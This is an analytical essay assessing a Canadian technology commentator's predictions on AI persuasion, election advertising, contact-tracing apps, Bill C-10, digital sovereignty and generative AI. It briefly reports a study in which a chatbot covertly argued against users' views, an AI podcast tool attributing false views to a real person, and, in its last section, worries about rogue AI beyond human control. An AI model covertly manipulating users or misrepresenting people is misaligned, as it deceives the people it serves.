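Experiments published in 2026 give a better idea of how much AI could do with that opportunity. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) studied 3,160 people. In one condition, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever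 the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

The danger is therefore greater than it looked when the film came out, though it differs somewhat from the one people usually fear. Open argument was very persuasive, while slipping arguments into everyday conversations had very little effect. Outside an experiment, however, people have to agree to the conversation, and many voters won't talk to a campaign's chatbot, just as many won't talk to a pollster. Opinions about one economic policy are probably also easier to change than a choice of party. Neither result shows whether data like Polly's would make the persuasion more effective.

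### Facebook's election advertisements

On *The Big Story* on March 21, 2019, Hirsh discussed political advertising on Facebook before that year's federal election, under new Canadian rules meant to make such advertising more transparent. Google had decided not to carry political ads, while Facebook had agreed to follow the rules. CityNews' *Facebook will play by Canada’s election rules* gives the episode's main question as whether that would matter. Hirsh also lists an undated piece for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, titled *Canadian Elections Can't Side-Step Social Media Influence*. In the summer of 2020, he returned to *The Big Story* to discuss companies' advertising boycott of Facebook and the upcoming US election.

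*Why are Twitter and Facebook taking a position on Canada's elections?* (Kermalli, 2019) cites a study of the 2019 election campaign by the Public Policy Forum, McGill University and New York University, which found no evidence of foreign activity through Facebook advertisements between September 11 and October 4. Laura Edelson, a New York University researcher who studies online political advertising, called the election "largely clean" (The Logic's *Letter from the editor*). The study doesn't refute the warning about Russian interference that Hirsh had passed on in 2018, because it covered only part of the campaign and one method of interference.

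The advertising rules have the same limitation. They let the public see who paid for an advertisement, but the register doesn't include hoaxes that users share for free. *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that tracks online disinformation, reports that Meta again promised to be open about political advertisements and showed users reminders to vote. But Meta was still blocking news, while false stories about the election remained available. Six years after the 2019 election, ad transparency had mostly failed to stop false stories.

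### Hirsh's case against contact-tracing apps

In early May 2020, as several provinces began to lift their first pandemic restrictions, Jordan Heath-Rawlings asked Hirsh on The Big Story whether phones could help trace infections. Hirsh called contact tracing, which means finding and warning people who have been near someone infected, "essential". Public health staff did it by interview, which was slow and took a lot of people, so he understood the appeal of an app that would do it automatically.

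"Unfortunately it doesn't work," Hirsh said of pandemic phone tracking. He said the apps weren't accurate enough and produced too many false positives. Not everyone had a smartphone or a good connection, he added, so an app would divide the population into people who got the service and people who didn't. He thought an app that only seemed to work could make people careless and spread the virus further. He also expected people to lie to it, for example by claiming exposure to get a few days off or hiding it because they needed the wages.

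Canada's app, COVID Alert, came out on July 31, 2020, first in Ontario. It used a system that Apple and Google designed together. Each phone broadcast random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stored the codes it received from phones nearby. A user who tested positive got a one-time key from the health authorities and could enter it to upload the codes their phone had sent. Other phones regularly downloaded these codes and checked for matches with the ones they had stored. The app warned users whose phones had been within about two metres of the infected person's phone for at least 15 minutes. It did not record anyone's location or name.

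This design addressed half of Hirsh's worry about lying. Nobody could report an infection without a key, so a prankster couldn't send a whole office home. But entering the key was voluntary and users could ignore warnings, so hiding an infection or an exposure was as easy as he expected.

### How accurate the apps were

Hirsh had a good point about accuracy. An app estimates distance from the strength of a radio signal, and bodies, bags and metal walls interfere with that signal. Leith and Farrell (2020) tested the Apple and Google system by placing volunteers with phones around a tram. Signal strength was only weakly related to the distance between phones. The Swiss and German apps' rules would have triggered no warnings, though many of the phones were within two metres of each other. The Italian app's rule would have flagged half of the close contacts but also half of the others, which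 is no better than warning people at random.

Results from real use were much better. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) covers the app's first three months in England and Wales. About 6% of the people the app warned later developed symptoms and tested positive, roughly the same proportion as among close contacts traced by hand. A warning means only that a person's risk is high enough to justify staying home, so the other 94% of warnings were not necessarily mistakes. If they are counted as false positives, manual tracing had about the same false-positive rate.

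Ferretti and colleagues (2024) later examined seven million contacts that the same app had flagged. They found that the longer a contact lasted, the more likely the person was to report a positive test, and that the app's risk estimates rose and fell with the actual risk. The two sets of findings are compatible because a tram is about the worst place to use Bluetooth, and a measurement that is unreliable for one encounter can still be informative over millions, particularly when many last for hours.

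### Why COVID Alert did so little

Hirsh's second reason, that some people have no smartphone, was true but turned out not to be the main problem. A warning requires both people to have the app, so if a share *a* of the population uses it and people mix at random, it covers *a* × *a* of contacts. Statistics Canada reported that about 84% of Canadians had a smartphone in 2020, so an app on every one of those phones would have covered about 71% of contacts. That would have left out many older and poorer people, as Hirsh said, but still have been very useful.

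COVID Alert fell far short of that. By the time the government shut it down in June 2022, people had downloaded it nearly seven million times, equal to about 18% of the population. At that level, the app would cover about 3% of contacts. Alberta and British Columbia never adopted it, and at first it didn't run on older phones. Only about 57,000 people used a key to report an infection, though Canada confirmed millions of cases while the app was running. So most of the gap came from people who had a suitable phone but no app, or had the app and didn't report.

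Even so, the app probably had some effect. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun et al., 2022) estimated that it prevented 6,284 to 10,894 infections and 57 to 101 deaths in six provinces from March to July 2021. The prevented infections were equal to at most about 3% of the cases recorded in Canada over those months.

In England and Wales, about 28% of the population used the app regularly. That is about one and a half times Canada's share of downloads, but by the same arithmetic it covers more than twice as many contacts. The app sent 1.7 million warnings in three months. Wymant and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many cases it prevented. They first modelled the effect of the warnings, multiplying the number of people warned by the chance that they were infected and by how much they were likely to have reduced their contacts. This gave about 284,000.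 They then compared similar neighbouring areas with different levels of app use, which gave about 594,000.

The first figure depends on guesses about how well people followed the advice. The second is more open to doubt, because people in areas where many install a health app may also be more careful in ways the matching didn't capture. Both figures have wide uncertainty ranges, but neither range includes zero. Kendall and colleagues (2023) extended the modelling to the app's first full year and estimated that it prevented about one million cases and 9,600 deaths.

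Hirsh was wrong that contact-tracing apps couldn't work, though he was nearly right about Canada's. He also said "it doesn't work" too early, in May 2020, before the Apple and Google system had reached the public. A better prediction would have been that an app's benefit would grow roughly with the square of the number of people willing to use it, and that governments would struggle to persuade enough of them.

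### The health score that Hirsh expected

Hirsh spent much of the interview on his prediction that governments or companies would eventually combine the data they already held, such as phone locations and shopping records, into a score for each person. The score might reflect how likely someone was to be infected, whether they were immune, or whether they did essential work. He said he was predicting such a system, not proposing it. He compared it to credit scores and to China's social credit systems, which he accurately described as a patchwork run by many organizations rather than a single national score.

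Canada never introduced a health score. The nearest thing was the vaccine passport, which the provinces began to require in restaurants and gyms in the fall of 2021. As Hirsh had expected, people's health status determined where they could go. But unlike a score that software calculates from people's purchases and movements, the passport was a yes-or-no check of a vaccination record, and anyone could see the rule and how to meet it.

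Hirsh's more useful argument was about time, which he added as a third factor when Heath-Rawlings asked how much privacy people would have to trade for freedom. He argued that a government with enough time to prepare can build privacy into a system, but that people in the middle of a crisis will accept whatever is available. COVID Alert supports the first point, since it warned people without giving the government a record of whom they had met. But to protect privacy, the app collected so little information in its first months that officials couldn't tell how many warnings it had sent, which made it harder to show the public that it was worth installing.

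He also feared that surveillance would happen "without telling people". In December 2021, news reports revealed that the Public Health Agency of Canada had been using location data from 33 million mobile devices to study how people moved during lockdowns. The data did not identify individuals, and the agency had published some of its findings, but most Canadians did not know their phones were included. In 2022, a House of Commons committee recommended that the government tell people about such programs and let them opt out. The federal privacy commissioner concluded in 2023 that the agency had not broken the law, because the data providers had removed enough identifying detail.

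## Internet regulation, generative AI and dependence on American technology

In the spring of 2021, Hirsh discussed Bill C-10 with host Jordan Heath-Rawlings on The Big Story. The government had introduced the bill in November 2020 to bring online services under the Broadcasting Act. Hirsh explained it as an extension of an old cultural policy, under which Canadian radio stations have to play a minimum share of Canadian music and cable companies pay into funds for Canadian programs. The bill would have let the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, require Netflix, Spotify and YouTube to pay as well and to give Canadian work more prominence.

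Hirsh agreed with the aim but called the bill "a policy disaster that's built on the best of intentions". He thought it might burden ordinary users while missing the large technology companies.

He overstated the first danger. When Heath-Rawlings asked whether the bill distinguished between YouTube and a podcast network like his own, Hirsh said it didn't, and wondered whether everyone would need a licence. But the bill didn't require online services to have licences, and under one of its clauses people did not become broadcasters by uploading material to social media. The Broadcasting Act also excludes material that is mostly text, so the CRTC could not have audited Heath-Rawlings's tweets about the Toronto Blue Jays.

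A real problem remained because in April 2021 the government had removed a second clause, which kept users' uploads themselves out of the CRTC's reach. Without it, the CRTC still couldn't regulate someone who posted a video, but it could set rules for how YouTube promoted that video, which matters a great deal to anyone who makes a living there. The government promised an amendment the same week as the interview. It then proposed to limit the CRTC's power over social media companies mainly to collecting money and information and promoting Canadian creators. This only partly answered the critics, many of whom were worried about promotion.

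Hirsh's second objection was better. He cited Dwayne Winseck, a Carleton University scholar who compares platforms to banks because people deposit data with them and the platforms profit from holding it. On this view, a law about Canadian culture deals with "one tiny arm of this many armed monster". A platform that recommends more Canadian songs still collects as much information about its listeners. Hirsh wanted the government to take its privacy and AI bill seriously instead. That bill died later in 2021, and its successor, which would also have regulated some uses of AI, died in January 2025.

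### Hirsh's alternative and the Online Streaming Act

Asked for a better approach, Hirsh told The Big Story that he would require platforms with more than $10 million in annual revenue to put "a tiny percentage" of it towards Canadian creators. A company could spend the money itself or give it to a creator fund in return for a tax rebate. Platforms would also show users Canadian creators when they logged in. Each company would decide whom to feature, with input from its users.

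This plan is simpler than the bill, but Hirsh's own objection applies to it too. If the percentage were 1%, a platform with $500 million in Canadian revenue would pay $5 million and keep all its data and its control over ranking. The plan would support Canadian creators without doing much to limit the platforms' power.

As later became obvious, a levy on revenue has the advantage of being harder to avoid than payments under the Online News Act. Meta could avoid those payments by blocking news, but a company can escape a revenue levy only by giving up the revenue.

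Hirsh also wanted cultural policy to help Canadians reach audiences abroad instead of just protecting them from American competition. Heath-Rawlings, who disclosed that the telecommunications and media company Rogers owned his podcast network, had complained that American shows dominated Canadian podcasting and that the bill offered independent producers nothing. Exporting through platforms would help some of these producers but make them more dependent on American companies, a dependence Hirsh was warning about four years later.

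Hirsh said platforms weren't neutral, since TikTok's staff chose which songs and stars to promote. A Forbes report in January 2023 later supported him. It said employees could boost selected videos, which they called "heating", and that these videos accounted for 1% to 2% of daily views. If staff already promote some people for business reasons, a requirement to promote Canadians is less of a change than it seems.

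Hirsh thought the bill might be dead, but that the government would more likely have to redraft it. The bill passed the House of Commons in June 2021 and died in the Senate when the prime minister called an election in August. The government introduced a revised version, the Online Streaming Act, which became law in April 2023. It restored the exclusion for users' uploads but let the CRTC make exceptions, depending partly on whether an upload earned money. In November 2023 the government directed the CRTC not to regulate social media creators' programs, including podcasts.

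The CRTC then adopted something like Hirsh's plan. It required online services with at least $10 million in annual Canadian broadcasting revenue to register. In June 2024 it ordered services with at least $25 million in such revenue and no affiliated Canadian broadcaster to contribute 5% of it. The CRTC expected this to raise about $200 million a year. Video services could spend part of their contribution directly on Canadian programs. Amazon, Apple and Spotify appealed, and in December 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal suspended their payments until it decided the case.

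The Act was still law in November 2026, but American companies dislike it, and the Trump administration wants Canada to weaken its digital laws. The Montreal think tank IRPP has published advice against doing so, on the grounds that a country that can't enforce its own laws on taxes, culture and the media has lost some of its autonomy.

Hirsh's position on C-10 is mostly compatible with his 2018 call for oversight of Facebook. He still wanted to "hold big tech accountable", but by 2021 he doubted that the government had "any competence whatsoever" to write technology laws or even distribute vaccines. If he thinks platforms are dangerous and the government is incompetent, he has to explain who should do the regulating. The best answer he could give is probably that a revenue threshold and a fixed percentage require much less judgment from officials than a broad mandate over the internet. That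 works for a levy, but regulating what platforms do with data would require a lot of expertise.

### Elbows Up and digital sovereignty

By March 2025, Canada's main worry about American technology companies had changed, after President Donald Trump imposed tariffs on Canada and talked about annexing it. Policy Options (2025), IRPP's magazine, argued that while the United States was a dependable ally, the benefits of American digital services outweighed the risk of coercion, and Canada even gained from cooperating with American surveillance. Canada could no longer safely assume that the United States was dependable.

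Heath-Rawlings and the producer Laura Palmer interviewed Hirsh on March 18 for the second episode of *Elbows Up*. The episode's premise, according to the producers' notes on the podcast app Metacast, is that nearly everything Canadians send digitally, even to each other, passes through American companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The producers also argue that Canada would find a technological war easier to win than a physical one, and that it has enough talented developers and hackers to secure itself and then serve other countries that have stopped trusting American technology. The notes give the episode's argument in the producers' words and don't show how far Hirsh qualified it.

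Canada does depend on foreign infrastructure. *Canada's Digital Crossroads*, by the Canadian security consultancy SecDev, says that 64% to 70% of Canada's internet traffic runs through American territory and that more than 80% of Canadian businesses rely on foreign-owned cloud providers for computing and storage. The traffic figure probably overstates how much Canada could avoid, since a Canadian who watches a video stored in California will send traffic there however good Canada's own network is.

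For some purposes, who owns the company holding data matters more than where the data is stored. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities with a valid order can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in another country. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. Data on a server in Quebec faces the same risk if an American company runs the server. Vass Bednar, who heads the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, complained in BetaKit's *Q&A* that the federal government's original document on digital sovereignty had dismissed this risk. In a post from the day the tariffs began, Geist (2025), a law professor, identified health data as another vulnerability that had attracted little attention.

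The other risk is that Washington could order a company to stop serving a customer. SecDev cites the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denies cutting off services to the court as a whole. Replacing a hospital's records system would take longer than the day an official needs to switch email providers.

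### What participatory cybersecurity can do

The episode spent about ten minutes on what it called participatory cybersecurity and another twelve on every Canadian's role. The general idea is that a network's security depends on everyone who uses it as well as the specialists who run it. A week later, *The great labour shortage of 2025* (2025), from Hirsh's newsletter Metaviews, gave the example of the senior American officials who had planned strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally included the editor of The Atlantic. It blamed "the people in charge" rather than the app, and recommended Signal to readers who would use it responsibly.

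Blaming the officials is fair, because they had secure government systems and chose not to use them. But the software may have contributed, since The Guardian later reported that an iPhone feature had suggested the editor's number as an update to another person's contact entry. Hirsh's argument against blaming users, from his talk on computer security, fits this evidence better than the newsletter does.

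Individual users can do more about their own security than about Facebook, so participatory cybersecurity doesn't necessarily contradict Hirsh's 2018 remark that they couldn't do anything about Facebook. One person quitting Facebook achieves little, but someone who starts using a password manager is safer even if nobody else does. Good habits also protect other people, since criminals often use one stolen account to get into an employer's network.

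However, good habits won't make Canada much less dependent on American technology. A careful employee still uses Microsoft's cloud if their company does. Signal itself is American, although it can't read users' encrypted messages and so has little to hand over. The most immediate threat to Canadians' use of Signal comes from Ottawa. In November 2026, Geist released a podcast episode with Signal's Udbhav Tiwari on why the service might leave Canada over Bill C-22's rules on encryption and data retention.

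### Could Canada replace American technology?

The strongest objection to the episode's optimism is cost. Microsoft said in December 2025 that it was investing $19 billion in Canada between 2023 and 2027. The federal government's main program for AI computing, announced in 2024, was worth up to $2 billion over five years. Some of the public money also goes to American companies. Ottawa promised up to $240 million to Cohere, a Toronto AI company, which was to buy computing power at a Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company.

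SecDev calls complete replacement impossible and wants Canada to bargain from its strengths. Potter (2026) reported in *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question* that John Weigelt of Microsoft and Michael Pelosi of Cohere made a similar case at a technology festival in September 2026, saying that Canada should choose which parts of AI it must control and not try to build everything at home. Microsoft benefits if Canada accepts this, but people with less commercial interest have reached the same conclusion, including in Policy Options' *Canada shouldn't try to build everything it needs for the AI era*.

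The objection defeats a plan to replace all American technology, but Canada could get much of the benefit by replacing a few systems. It could keep health records and government email on systthat Canadian companies own and run, and leave video streaming on American platforms. It could also require that public agencies be able to move their data to another provider, which would make a threat to cut them off less frightening. BetaKit's *Can Canada function without American tech?* describes an exercise in which the Canadian Shield Institute imagined Canada losing all American technology overnight. The result is bleak, but some services have viable Canadian alternatives, and those are the obvious places to start.

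The hope of selling to the rest of the world is harder to defend. The Dutch parliament passed motions in 2025 calling for less dependence on American software and hardware, so there is demand. But a Dutch ministry that wants to avoid foreign control has good reason to buy from a Dutch or German company. Canada also shares intelligence with the United States and sends much of its internet traffic through it, so it would have to fix its own exposure before marketing itself as a safe alternative. It would probably do better selling particular products, such as security software that customers can run on their own machines, than offering a general replacement for Amazon.

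### Generative AI and small producers

Hirsh is much more enthusiastic about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, than his criticism of platforms might suggest. He explained why in *Journalism, Mainstream Media, and the Rise of AI* (2025), an episode of Red-Tory, a podcast he hosts with the pollster Allan Gregg. Their guest was Erich Archer, who runs a community television station in Massachusetts.

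Hirsh began his argument with journalism, which he described as a method anybody can practise. He wanted to judge journalists by their track records instead of their employers. He said that mainstream media had policed who got to speak, and that Trump's movement had exploited the resulting alienation. He admitted to a "very selfish perspective", because the mainstream media, apart from public broadcasters, had always rejected him.

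Gregg replied with the conventional view that the loss of gatekeepers caused the trouble. He said newspapers had professional standards and editors, whereas now "every crackpot in the world" could have a podcast. Hirsh rejected this "wholeheartedly" and said conspiracy theorists had won online because scientists and public health officials hadn't competed with them there.

He is probably right that institutions were slow to adapt, but this doesn't answer Gregg's point about standards. A newspaper pays for an editor to check a story and a lawyer to defend it. Even a freelancer with an excellent track record needs that editing and legal support, and a new freelancer has no track record for readers to judge.

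AI makes some of this work cheaper. Archer said he used to need a camera crew, a budget and a babysitter to shoot a video, but could now work on nights and weekends and make content that people would pay for. He paid US$200 a month for ChatGPT and considered it obviously worthwhile. In an earlier conversation with Archer, on Metaviews to the Future's *The Future of Storytelling* (2025), Hirsh said he had gone back to podcasting because the tools had automated much of the production.

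Gregg's experience was more mixed. Hirsh had put some of Gregg's speeches and articles into Google's NotebookLM, which turned them into a podcast with two artificial hosts in 22 minutes. Gregg found the first half scarily accurate. In the third quarter, the hosts guessed at his opinions from what people with similar ideas tend to believe, and in the last part they attributed views to him he strongly disagreed with. He didn't know how he would cope if somebody hostile did this to him. The errors were especially awkward because a listener would have stopped checking after such a long accurate stretch.

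Hirsh concluded that a human still had to do the critical thinking and editing. A study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC later that year supported this. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including the CBC, checked AI assistants' answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in about 45% of them. Newer models may do better, but small producers have the least time to check the output, so AI saves them less than the production time suggests.

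The conversation also passed over copyright too quickly. Archer had used an Annie Leibovitz photograph as a starting point for AI images and said that creative changes got him to "fair use really quickly". Fair use is an American doctrine, while Canada has fair dealing, which covers only listed purposes such as criticism, parody and news reporting, so a Canadian producer shouldn't rely on Archer's explanation.

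### Who owns the tools

Cheap production doesn't give small producers an audience. If AI lets ten times as many people make videos, they will compete for viewers' limited time, and the platforms' ranking software will matter more. Hirsh's 2021 remarks about TikTok suggest that this would give the platforms more power over who succeeds.

Canada's older media are concentrated too. Tworek and Wanless's *How to Confront Canada's Digital Dependence* reports that an American hedge fund with ties to Trump owns a majority of Postmedia, one of the country's largest newspaper groups, and that about 2.5 million Canadians live in places with almost no local news. AI could help someone start a local news site in those places, mainly by transcribing council meetings and drafting routine stories, but the site would still have to compete with Facebook for local advertising.

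ChatGPT, NotebookLM and the image generator Midjourney, which Archer used most, all come from American companies. Hirsh compared offering free versions to the methods of "any good drug dealer", who gets customers hooked and then charges them. A producer who builds a business around one of these tools has to accept its price increases or learn another tool.

Open models are a partial solution. Gregg asked what it meant that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose low costs had just shaken the industry, was open source. Hirsh said it was transparent about its research methods. He didn't mention that people can download the model itself, which is the most useful part for a small producer. They can run it on their own or rented computers, and the company can't take it back or raise its price. However, the largest models need expensive hardware, so many producers would still rent from a cloud company.

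Hirsh discussed the power of platforms again in April 2026 on Tony Chapman's podcast, *Chatter That Matters*. According to Chapman's description on Radio and Podcast, they also talked about education and Hirsh's farm, which has a fast fibre connection and doubles as a research space for agriculture, media and technology.

### AI beyond human control

Hirsh doesn't discuss AI escaping human control or threatening human survival in the 2018 CBC column, the Big Story interviews on contact tracing and Bill C-10, or the Red-Tory episode. The published descriptions of the *Elbows Up* and *Chatter That Matters* interviews don't mention either subject. He comes closest on Red-Tory, where he says AI might become "hard for anyone to control". He meant that companies were using each other's models to train new ones, and that anyone with the skills could install the results. He was agreeing with Archer,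 who had just said he hoped no single company could keep AI to itself.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, thinks humanity might struggle to prevail against rogue AI systems (Nichols, 2026, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*). The spread of models that Hirsh and Archer welcomed looks worse from this perspective, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies.

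Hirsh told Gregg that an AI system "doesn't think" and is just "a mathematical model". That isn't a good reason to dismiss Christiano's worry, though it might suggest that Hirsh would. Safety depends on what a system can do and whether people can stop it, and a program that trades shares can lose a fortune without understanding money. Hirsh now offers to speak to broadcasters about "the governance of autonomous systems". This could include that safety question, but it could equally mean deciding who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake, such as ordering the wrong cattle feed.
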